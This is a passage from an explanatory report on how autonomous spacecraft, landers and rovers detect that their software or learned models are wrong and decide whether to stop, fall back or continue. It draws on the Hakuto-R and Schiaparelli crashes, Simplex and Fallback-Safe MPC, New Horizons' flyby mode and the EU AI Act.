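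*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had carried out more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days, including over 12,000 activities and 20 km of driving. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the planner has significantly reduced the rover's idle time. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

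These October 2026 results are good evidence that the planner is useful and can run for years, but they don't measure how often it made a poor choice. A planner could raise productivity by 10% and still sometimes drop an observation that a person would have kept.

### Hakuto-R at the crater rim

On 26 April 2023, Japan time, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft, Hakuto-R Mission 1, on the Moon. The lander estimated its altitude with an inertial measurement unit and measured it with a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reports that the two converged during the first part of the descent, so they appeared to confirm each other.

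The lander then crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km. The measured altitude rose sharply, but the estimated altitude didn't. A software filter rejected any measurement too far from the estimate, on the assumption that the rangefinder had failed, so from then on the software ignored a rangefinder that was working correctly. ispace (2023) says it included the filter to keep the lander stable if a sensor malfunctioned.

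When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km up. It kept descending at less than 1 metre per second, and at that speed it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel before then, fell, and hit the surface at over 100 metres per second.

The lander transmitted throughout the descent, and ispace found the most likely cause in the lander's flight data. Independent evidence also came from a NASA orbiter, which photographed the debris on the day of the crash, and from amateur radio observers. Before ispace published its findings, those observers had concluded from the lander's signal that it was in free fall, according to Mehta's *Moon Monday #129*.

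Several signals could have corrected the estimate. A faulty rangefinder may give one wild reading or get stuck, but this one presumably kept giving readings that changed smoothly as the lander descended. The scheduled landing time passed without a touchdown. Maps of the Moon show the crater rim, so engineers could have programmed the software to expect the jump.

ispace says its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the lander's new route. This was partly because the company changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021. The original site was on a plain with few craters, and according to Mehta, ispace chose the final one only a month before launch. The filter suited the conditions the team had tested, but crossing the rim took the lander outside them.

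### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, reached Mars on 19 October 2016. It had to estimate both its altitude and its *attitude*, the direction it was facing. Its radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software calculated

altitude = distance × cos(angle between the axis and straight down).

If the lander points straight down, the cosine is 1 and the altitude equals the distance.

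The attitude came from an IMU, which measured how fast the lander was turning. According to the official inquiry's findings, given in *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the lander swung faster than the IMU could measure when the parachute opened. The IMU set a flag, and while the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

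The team believed that the flag lasted 15 milliseconds, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if it had. At 150 degrees per second, for example, a 15-millisecond flag would add only about 2 degrees to the estimated angle, while a flag lasting a full second would add 150.

The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally under its parachute. When the radar switched on, it worked correctly too. But with the wrong attitude, a distance of 4 km gave an altitude of

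4 km × cos 165° = −3.9 km.

The software did detect a problem, because its check of the radar against the IMU failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that such a failure would come from the radar, but they had also decided that the lander couldn't land without it. So after the time limit, the software used the radar's readings anyway, together with the false attitude.

The negative altitude then triggered the final steps of the landing. The lander released its parachute and fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. It was still about 3.7 km above the ground, and it hit the surface about 34 seconds later at roughly 150 metres per second.

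Engineers could reconstruct these events because Schiaparelli sent data to its mothership during the descent. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) calls that transmission crucial to the analysis. A NASA orbiter photographed the impact site the next day.

The inquiry recommended several checks that need no additional sensors. Software can reject a negative altitude, or one that drops from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. It can also reject an attitude that contradicts the radar, since a radar facing the sky would not receive echoes from the ground. After rejecting the bad value, the lander would still have needed another way to land. The inquiry thought the radar could have provided a new estimate of the lander's tilt, but nobody had written the software to use it that way.

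### Which signals and checks mattered?

| Case | What was wrong | Signal that could have helped | Check or rule that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity, flight 6 | Times recorded for the pictures | The gap left by the missing picture | Corrections based on the wrong times |
| Ingenuity, flight 72 | Probably the velocity estimate | Falling number of features on flights 70 and 71 | None identified |
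| Perseverance's position | Small odometry errors that add up | Match with the orbital map | Growing safety zones, which cost time |
| Hakuto-R | Estimated altitude | Map of the crater, steady later readings, no touchdown | Filter that rejected the rangefinder |
| Schiaparelli | Estimated attitude | Negative altitude, radar echoes | Rule that used the radar with the false attitude |

In both lander crashes, the software correctly detected that two sources disagreed, but the designers had assumed that the radar or rangefinder would be at fault. The IMU-based estimate was wrong each time.

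Hakuto-R might have survived if its software had always used its rangefinder. But Schiaparelli's software did use its radar, and that led directly to the crash because the altitude calculation also depended on an estimate of the lander's attitude, which was wrong. Both landers needed a third piece of evidence, such as a terrain map or a physical limit, to show which source was wrong.

Much like Hakuto-R's filter, a check on Perseverance rejects a position that is too far from the rover's estimate. If the estimate is badly wrong, the check could reject the right position. After a false rejection, a rover usually stops and waits for help from Earth. A descending lander can't wait, so the same check can be dangerous there.

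These cases don't show whether such filters do more harm than good. Suppose a filter prevents three crashes in 100 landings and causes one. The crash would lead to an investigation and news reports, while the three landings it saved might go unnoticed outside the company. Published cases are few and favour dramatic failures, so nobody can use them to estimate how often self-checks work. Success can also hide weaknesses. Jan Woerner, then ESA's director general, said engineers would probably not have found Schiaparelli's other weak spots if it had landed safely.

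### Do the lessons carry over to machine learning?

The same testing problems apply to AI models. Schiaparelli's engineers ran many simulations with random variations, but their parachute model left out the rapid changes in the canopy's area that can cause violent swinging, and more runs of the same simulation would not have added them. A learned terrain model has the same problem if its training and test images both lack a kind of soil. Hakuto-R's change of landing site was like moving a trained model to a place outside its operational design domain.

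The physical checks work for only some models. If a neural network estimated Perseverance's position, engineers could still limit the size of each correction and compare the result with odometry. They could also reject negative answers from a network that estimated altitude. Nash and colleagues considered work that uses neural networks to estimate position, but noted that such networks often need a lot of training data and are too large to send to Mars and run there easily.

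Engineers have much less to check when a model rates ground as safe or unsafe, because "safe" is always a possible answer, whereas an altitude of −3.9 km is impossible. The closest equivalent to the altitude check is to compare the slip a model predicts with the slip the rover measures, which works only once the rover is on that ground.

Conventional software is also easier to investigate than a neural network. The inquiry could trace Schiaparelli's crash through each calculation, from the flag to the false attitude and the negative altitude. Engineers can record every number inside a neural network too, but those numbers usually have no such clear meaning. When a generative AI model planned routes for Perseverance in December 2025, the team checked the resulting commands on Earth before the rover moved. Engineers can't do this when a model has to decide during a landing.

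## When should the system stop, fall back or continue?

A system that works out of contact needs rules, written before departure, for responding to signs that its model may be wrong. For example, a rover needs to stop often enough to avoid getting stuck in sand, but it will make little progress if it stops for every odd-looking image.

### How much risk justifies a stop?

Suppose a rover can either drive on or stop for a day while people on Earth study the ground ahead. Let p be the probability that driving on leads to an error that destroys the rover, L the loss if that happens, and C the cost of stopping. The expected loss from driving on is p × L, so stopping is better when

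p > C / L.

If a lost day counts as 1 and a lost rover as 1,000, the limit is 0.1%.

Only harmful errors count towards p. If a terrain model is wrong about 5% of the patches it rates safe, but only one in 100 of those mistakes traps the rover, p is 0.05% per patch and the rover should drive on.

The limit also changes during a mission. If the 1,000 is the number of working days the rover has left, the limit rises to 1% when only 100 remain. If winter is coming and each lost day counts as 20, the original limit rises to 2%.

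This simple rule assumes that stopping removes the danger. If r is the probability of losing the rover anyway after a stop, stopping is better when

p − r > C / L.

Suppose p is 0.3%, but a day of study on Earth would reduce the risk only to 0.25%. Stopping would lower the risk by just 0.05 percentage points, so the rover might as well drive on. Stopping can also add to r, for example if a solar-powered rover halts in a shadow and can't recharge.

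### What an alarm means

The rover can't measure p, so it has to infer p from a monitor. Suppose the terrain model fails in 1% of driving hours. The monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the hours with a failure and in 5% of the hours without one. Over 10,000 hours, it raises 90 alarms in the 100 hours with a failure and 495 in the 9,900 hours without one. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, signal a real failure.

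That figure depends heavily on how common failures are.

| Hours with a failure | Chance of a failure after an alarm | Chance of a failure without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |

An operator without labels doesn't know which row applies in new conditions, or whether the monitor's own error rates have changed.

Stopping can be right even when most alarms are false. If one failure in 50 would destroy the rover, an alarm in the 1% case means a 0.3% risk of losing it, which is above the 0.1% limit. If only one failure in 500 would destroy it, the risk is 0.03% and the rover should keep driving.

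A second method can make many stops unnecessary. Suppose the rover also has a heat sensor with the same error rates as the monitor, and their errors are independent. If both raise an alarm, the chance of a real failure is 77%. If only the monitor does, the chance is 1.9%. Since one failure in 50 destroys the rover, the risk of losing it in that case is below the limit.

Stopping for all 585 alarms would lose 585 days. Checking the heat sensor first would reduce this to about 106 days, but it would also miss nine real failures, with an expected loss of 180 days. The total loss would still fall by about half. If the two methods share errors, the heat sensor will miss more real failures and the reduction will be smaller.

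### A ladder of responses

Stopping is one of several possible responses. Engineers can arrange them in order of cost and require stronger evidence for the more expensive ones.

| Response | Suitable signal | What a rover might do |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Slight drift in the inputs | Save some images for people to label later |
| Widen margins | Growing uncertainty about position or slip | Keep farther away from rocks and slopes |
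| Consult a second method | Low confidence, or conflicting answers about one patch | Compare the model's rating with a heat sensor |
| Restrict functions | Conditions outside the operational design domain | Keep driving on bedrock but not on sand |
| Hand over to a fallback | Measured slip far above the prediction, or a known-answer test that still fails after a reload | Follow only routes that people have approved |
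| Enter safe mode | Danger to power, temperature, communication or the main computer | Suspend all other work and wait for instructions |

An input alarm alone usually justifies only a minor response. In the runway experiment, the model was hardly more likely to be wrong on images the input monitor rejected than on the rest. A failed checksum is much stronger evidence and justifies reloading the model.

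Restricting one function can protect a more important one. Castano and colleagues describe a scenario in which a spacecraft's power use rises unexpectedly during an engine burn. The software interrupts and reschedules a camera observation, and the burn continues. A system can also restrict the instructions a model accepts. The system in *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) turns written commands into flight paths near another spacecraft. Its monitor rejects commands unlike those in the training data.

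*Safe mode* keeps a spacecraft powered, at a safe temperature and in communication, and suspends other work. The spacecraft Cassini was programmed to enter it whenever it detected a condition that needed action from controllers on Earth, according to NASA JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*. It then stopped sending scientific data and reported only on its own condition. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) describe a database of 240 entries into safe mode by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which launched in 1989. Juno entered safe mode during its 71st close approach to Jupiter in April 2025 and later returned to normal operations (SatNews, *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode*, 2025).

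A wrong terrain rating would leave the rover's power, temperature and radio readings normal, so it wouldn't trigger an ordinary safe mode. Engineers have to program separate triggers for the model.

The system should record every response, including minor ones. Castano and colleagues warn that decisions made on board can hide anomalies from operators. If a rover widens its margins without reporting it, the team on Earth may notice that the rover is slower but not that its model is getting worse.

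### Simplex

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a complex controller with a simple fallback, because engineers can often prove that a simple controller is correct but can rarely do so for a complex one. The complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches control to the fallback when the system approaches a state from which the fallback could no longer recover.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is right whatever the fast program does.

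A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. The monitor therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, and accepts even a poor command if it could. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary one was based on that of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

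Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the idea to a neural network that balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. They described the pendulum's state by a list x of two angles and the speeds at which they change, and calculated an index

xᵀPx,

where P is a table of numbers derived from the behaviour of the simple controller. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and still. As long as it is below 1, the simple controller should be able to recover. The monitor checks every 2 milliseconds and hands over when the index reaches 1, or when the network's answers arrive late. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied it, and the network then took over again.

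The limit of 1 is an approximation. Nesti and colleagues tested states along the boundary, varying the simulation's parameters by 5%, and found none that the simple controller couldn't handle, but they note that sampling can't guarantee there are none. The monitor should also check the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum too far before the next check. They left this check out because timing was tight, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

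A very cautious boundary makes the simple controller take over when it doesn't need to. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) use several simple controllers and recalculate the boundary for the current situation, which gives the complex controller more room to operate. Their mobile robot remained safe when they injected faults.

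Another extension, presented in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), goes beyond immediate safety by checking whether each command leaves the rest of the mission achievable. For example, a detour can avoid every obstacle but use so much energy that the vehicle can't reach its next checkpoint.

Simplex needs a reliable measurement of the system's state. The pendulum's angle sensors work independently of the network, but a rover has no sensor that directly measures how firm the sand ahead is. If the monitor gets that information from the terrain model, it will make the same mistakes as the model. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that such shared failures can defeat both the command check and the fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception itself and lets the learned and safety-checked parts cooperate, but the safety-checked part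 must still be able to detect the hazard.

### When may the model take over again?

If the monitor used the same threshold to hand over control and to return it, it could switch controllers many times a second when the pendulum was near the limit. Nesti and colleagues note that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. Their monitor hands over control at an index of 1 but returns it only when the index falls below 0.1. A rover could similarly hand over control when slip exceeds 0.4 and return it only after slip has stayed below 0.2 for 20 metres.

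Good readings after a handover are weak evidence about the model. If the rover moves from sand to bedrock, slip will fall even though the model still mispredicts slip on sand. Engineers can run the model in shadow mode while the fallback drives, and compare its predictions with the slip the rover measures. The model should resume control on sand only if it has predicted slip there correctly.

Some failures produce no alarm at all, so the model's authority should also expire some time after the last trusted check. Suppose that on each day there is a 0.2% chance that a failure begins which no monitor can detect, and that driving with such a failure has a 2% daily chance of destroying the rover. After t days without a check, the daily risk is about

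0.2% × t × 2%.

This reaches the limit of 0.1% after 25 days. The rover could then stay on ground that people have approved until somebody has checked a new sample of the model's outputs. A known-answer test would not restart the 25-day count, because it shows only that the model is unchanged. Unlabelled data cannot supply the 0.2% either, so that figure has to come from earlier missions or tests on new terrain.

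The decision to restore a model's control should rest on evidence from outside the model. Otherwise, a model that adapts itself could regain control just by becoming more confident. A pendulum's monitor can restore control automatically because it measures the angles directly. When the decision depends on whether the model's answers are right, a person with labels or an independent method has to make it.

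### Fallback-Safe MPC

A vehicle can't always use its fallback. A drone that loses its vision could land, but not above a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by controlling the vehicle, even when nothing is wrong, so that a usable fallback is always available.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC makes both a normal plan and an escape plan each time. The escape plan must work without the camera model and end in a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without that model, such as standing on clear ground. Both plans start with the same action, so if the monitor raises an alarm after it, the vehicle can carry out the rest of the escape plan.

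In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It kept a landing place on the near side within reach and slowed down until it found a plan that would take it safely to the far side. Another drone took no such precautions and had to crash-land on the road when its vision failed.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline and which way it was pointing. They had trained it on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. They counted an estimate as faulty if it was wrong by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

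The monitor used a second network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike the training images. To choose the alarm threshold, Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 runs in which they knew the aircraft's true position and examined how unusual the image was at the first fault in each. They then tested the system on 900 new runs.

The monitor kept the share of missed faults below the guaranteed limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it braked, it would have failed otherwise.

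The guarantee depends on how many faults the recorded runs contain. With n faults, the method can't ensure a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) unless it always raises an alarm. A 10% limit on the miss rate requires at least ten faults, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 1,000. If faults occurred on only 1% of drives, a 10% miss rate would still keep missed faults to 0.1% of all drives, but engineers would have to justify the 1% figure separately.

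The guarantee also assumes that the mission resembles the recorded runs. The 100 runs included the kinds of bad weather used in the tests, so the experiment doesn't show how the monitor would handle something nobody had anticipated. The method also doesn't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm, which is acceptable for an aircraft that can wait on the runway for help but not for a rover that has to keep working for years.

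### Finding a fallback in unfamiliar places

In these experiments, engineers defined the safe places beforehand. A drone over an unfamiliar city has to find safe places itself, and a roof that looks flat and empty may be on fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor called FORTRESS, which uses large AI models to look for safe places and likely dangers. These models are slow, so the drone consults them during normal flight and stores the results.

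| Task on the drone | Average time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | 5.8 s | Before an alarm |
| List possible dangers | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model | Before an alarm |
| Judge whether a place is dangerous | 0.01 s | After an alarm |
| Plan a path | 1.3 s | After an alarm |

At 10 metres per second, a drone would travel 58 metres while it looked for landing places, but only 13 metres while it planned a path to one it had already found.

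FORTRESS judges a place quickly by comparing a short description of it with the stored list of dangers. For example, a person on a ladder is close to the danger "worker injury", though a person or a ladder alone may be harmless. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the judgements made with three language models were 90%, 73% and 66% accurate, averaged over safe and dangerous descriptions. The best model on the robot data was the worst on two artificial datasets, so engineers need labelled examples from a similar place to choose a model well.

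FORTRESS still relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm. It also treats dangers as fixed areas, although Ganai and colleagues suggest extending it to moving obstacles and changing conditions such as wind.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) tested a monitor with programmed recovery actions on a real robot that packs reels. Over 40 trials, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures. The robot recovered from 13 of those 15 and completed 35 trials overall. The monitor triggered no unnecessary recoveries, but with only 40 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% of trials.

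### Phases with no safe stop

A spacecraft entering orbit has to fire its engine at the right time or it will fly past the planet, and a lander under its parachute can't wait for advice. NASA's *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* defines a critical event as one that must succeed for the mission to meet its goals. During such an event, stopping can do as much harm as the failure it is meant to prevent. C/L is then close to 100%, so under the stopping rule the system should almost never stop.

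The spacecraft instead needs to be *fail-operational*, which means it can keep working after a fault. Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* that a serious fault would normally make the New Horizons spacecraft suspend its commands and enter safe mode. But from seven days before its closest approach to Pluto on 14 July 2015 until two days after, it would keep following its commands and save as many observations as it could. A message to Earth and back took almost nine hours, so the team could not have stepped in during the flyby.

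The normal response occurred three days before that period began. On 4 July, the main computer was compressing data and storing the flyby commands at the same time, and the two tasks overloaded it. The software switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft into safe mode. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, describes the recovery:

- *4 July, 1:54 p.m. (US Eastern time).* The team lost contact. The signal returned at 3:11 p.m.
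- *4 p.m.* A review board met, and at about 10:30 p.m. the mission's managers and other stakeholders approved a recovery plan.
- *5 July, 3:40 a.m.* The team sent the first recovery commands.
- *6 July, about 9:30 a.m.* The team confirmed that the last recovery steps were complete.
- *7 July.* The flyby commands started on schedule.

According to NASA, the cause was a timing flaw in the commands, not a hardware or software fault. The mission lost almost three days of planned work. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that 30 of 496 observations were lost, none of them needed for the main scientific goals. If the same delay had happened during the flyby itself, the spacecraft would have missed most of what it had travelled nine years to observe. In flyby mode, however, it would have restarted and rejoined its schedule in about seven minutes.

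The team had planned the flyby around those seven minutes. It scheduled each of the most important observations more than once, far enough apart that a restart would spoil only one attempt. It expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault. The special mode began seven days before the closest approach and most of these observations began three days before the approach, so a fault just before the mode started would have left just enough time to recover.

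The team also prepared a second set of commands in case there was dust near Pluto. With those commands, the spacecraft would have flown for four hours with its antenna facing forward as a shield, and would have missed some observations. The team chose the normal set after a last search for hazards found none. The day before the closest approach, the spacecraft finished sending home a sample of its best data so far, in case it didn't survive.

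Engineers could apply the same pattern to a model used in a landing by putting the strictest checks before the last moment when the lander can still wait, and preparing two ways to continue after it. Suppose the landing site chosen by the model normally carries a 2% risk of a crash, and a site chosen in advance from orbital maps carries an 8% risk. The lander should normally use the model's site, but if an alarm raises the estimated risk there to 15%, it should switch to the mapped site. The monitor can therefore help the lander choose the less dangerous site even when both are dangerous.

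### Is it better to stop too often?

The argument for stopping early is that a mission can usually recover from losing a day but not from losing its rover. Indirect signs can also miss a failure completely, so it seems reasonable to act on the few warnings they give. When Cassini entered safe mode in November 2010, it was expected to miss a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan, but 53 more were planned. The program manager, Bob Mitchell, said the spacecraft had responded exactly as it should.

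But frequent stops add up, as the 585 days in the earlier example show. Engineers who see mostly false alarms may be tempted to raise the threshold until the monitor misses real failures. Precautions can also do harm, as with Perseverance's halted drives and Hakuto-R's filter.

Stopping isn't always safe or even possible. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug, which it can put down only if a suitable surface is within reach. Even after reaching a safe state, the robot still has to work out whether it can continue the task.

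Stopping makes most sense when it does little harm and gives someone time to learn more about the problem. A rover parked on level bedrock with full batteries can wait a day for an expert's opinion. If it is halfway up a slope with winter approaching, and the experts would have only the same images the rover has, stopping may just delay the same risky decision.

### Rules and guidance

Aviation has long allowed parts that engineers can't fully verify, as long as something more reliable limits what they can do. Sha describes a flight guidance system that was too complex to meet Level A, the highest level of DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time. It reached only Level C, but it could still steer a Level A autopilot, even though the flight control system as a whole had to meet Level A.

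Newer guidance addresses machine learning directly. *GURU* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to engineering and mission operations, summarises guidance from the European and US aviation authorities and a joint industry standard still in development. These require independent verification of learned components during development. The paper also reports that the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that are significant for safety.

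NASA's report on critical events in space missions lists actions to ensure that teams collect and analyse data from these events. Investigators needed such data to explain the crashes of Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R, although collecting it would not save a lander in trouble.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also addresses stopping and falling back for systems it classes as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 15, measures to make a system robust may include backup or fail-safe plans. The Act doesn't set a probability of error at which a system must stop, so operators still have to work one out. A stop button works in a sealed power station with staff on site, but it is of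 little use on a vehicle that receives the signal 24 minutes later. Such a vehicle has to detect the problem and reach a safe state by itself.
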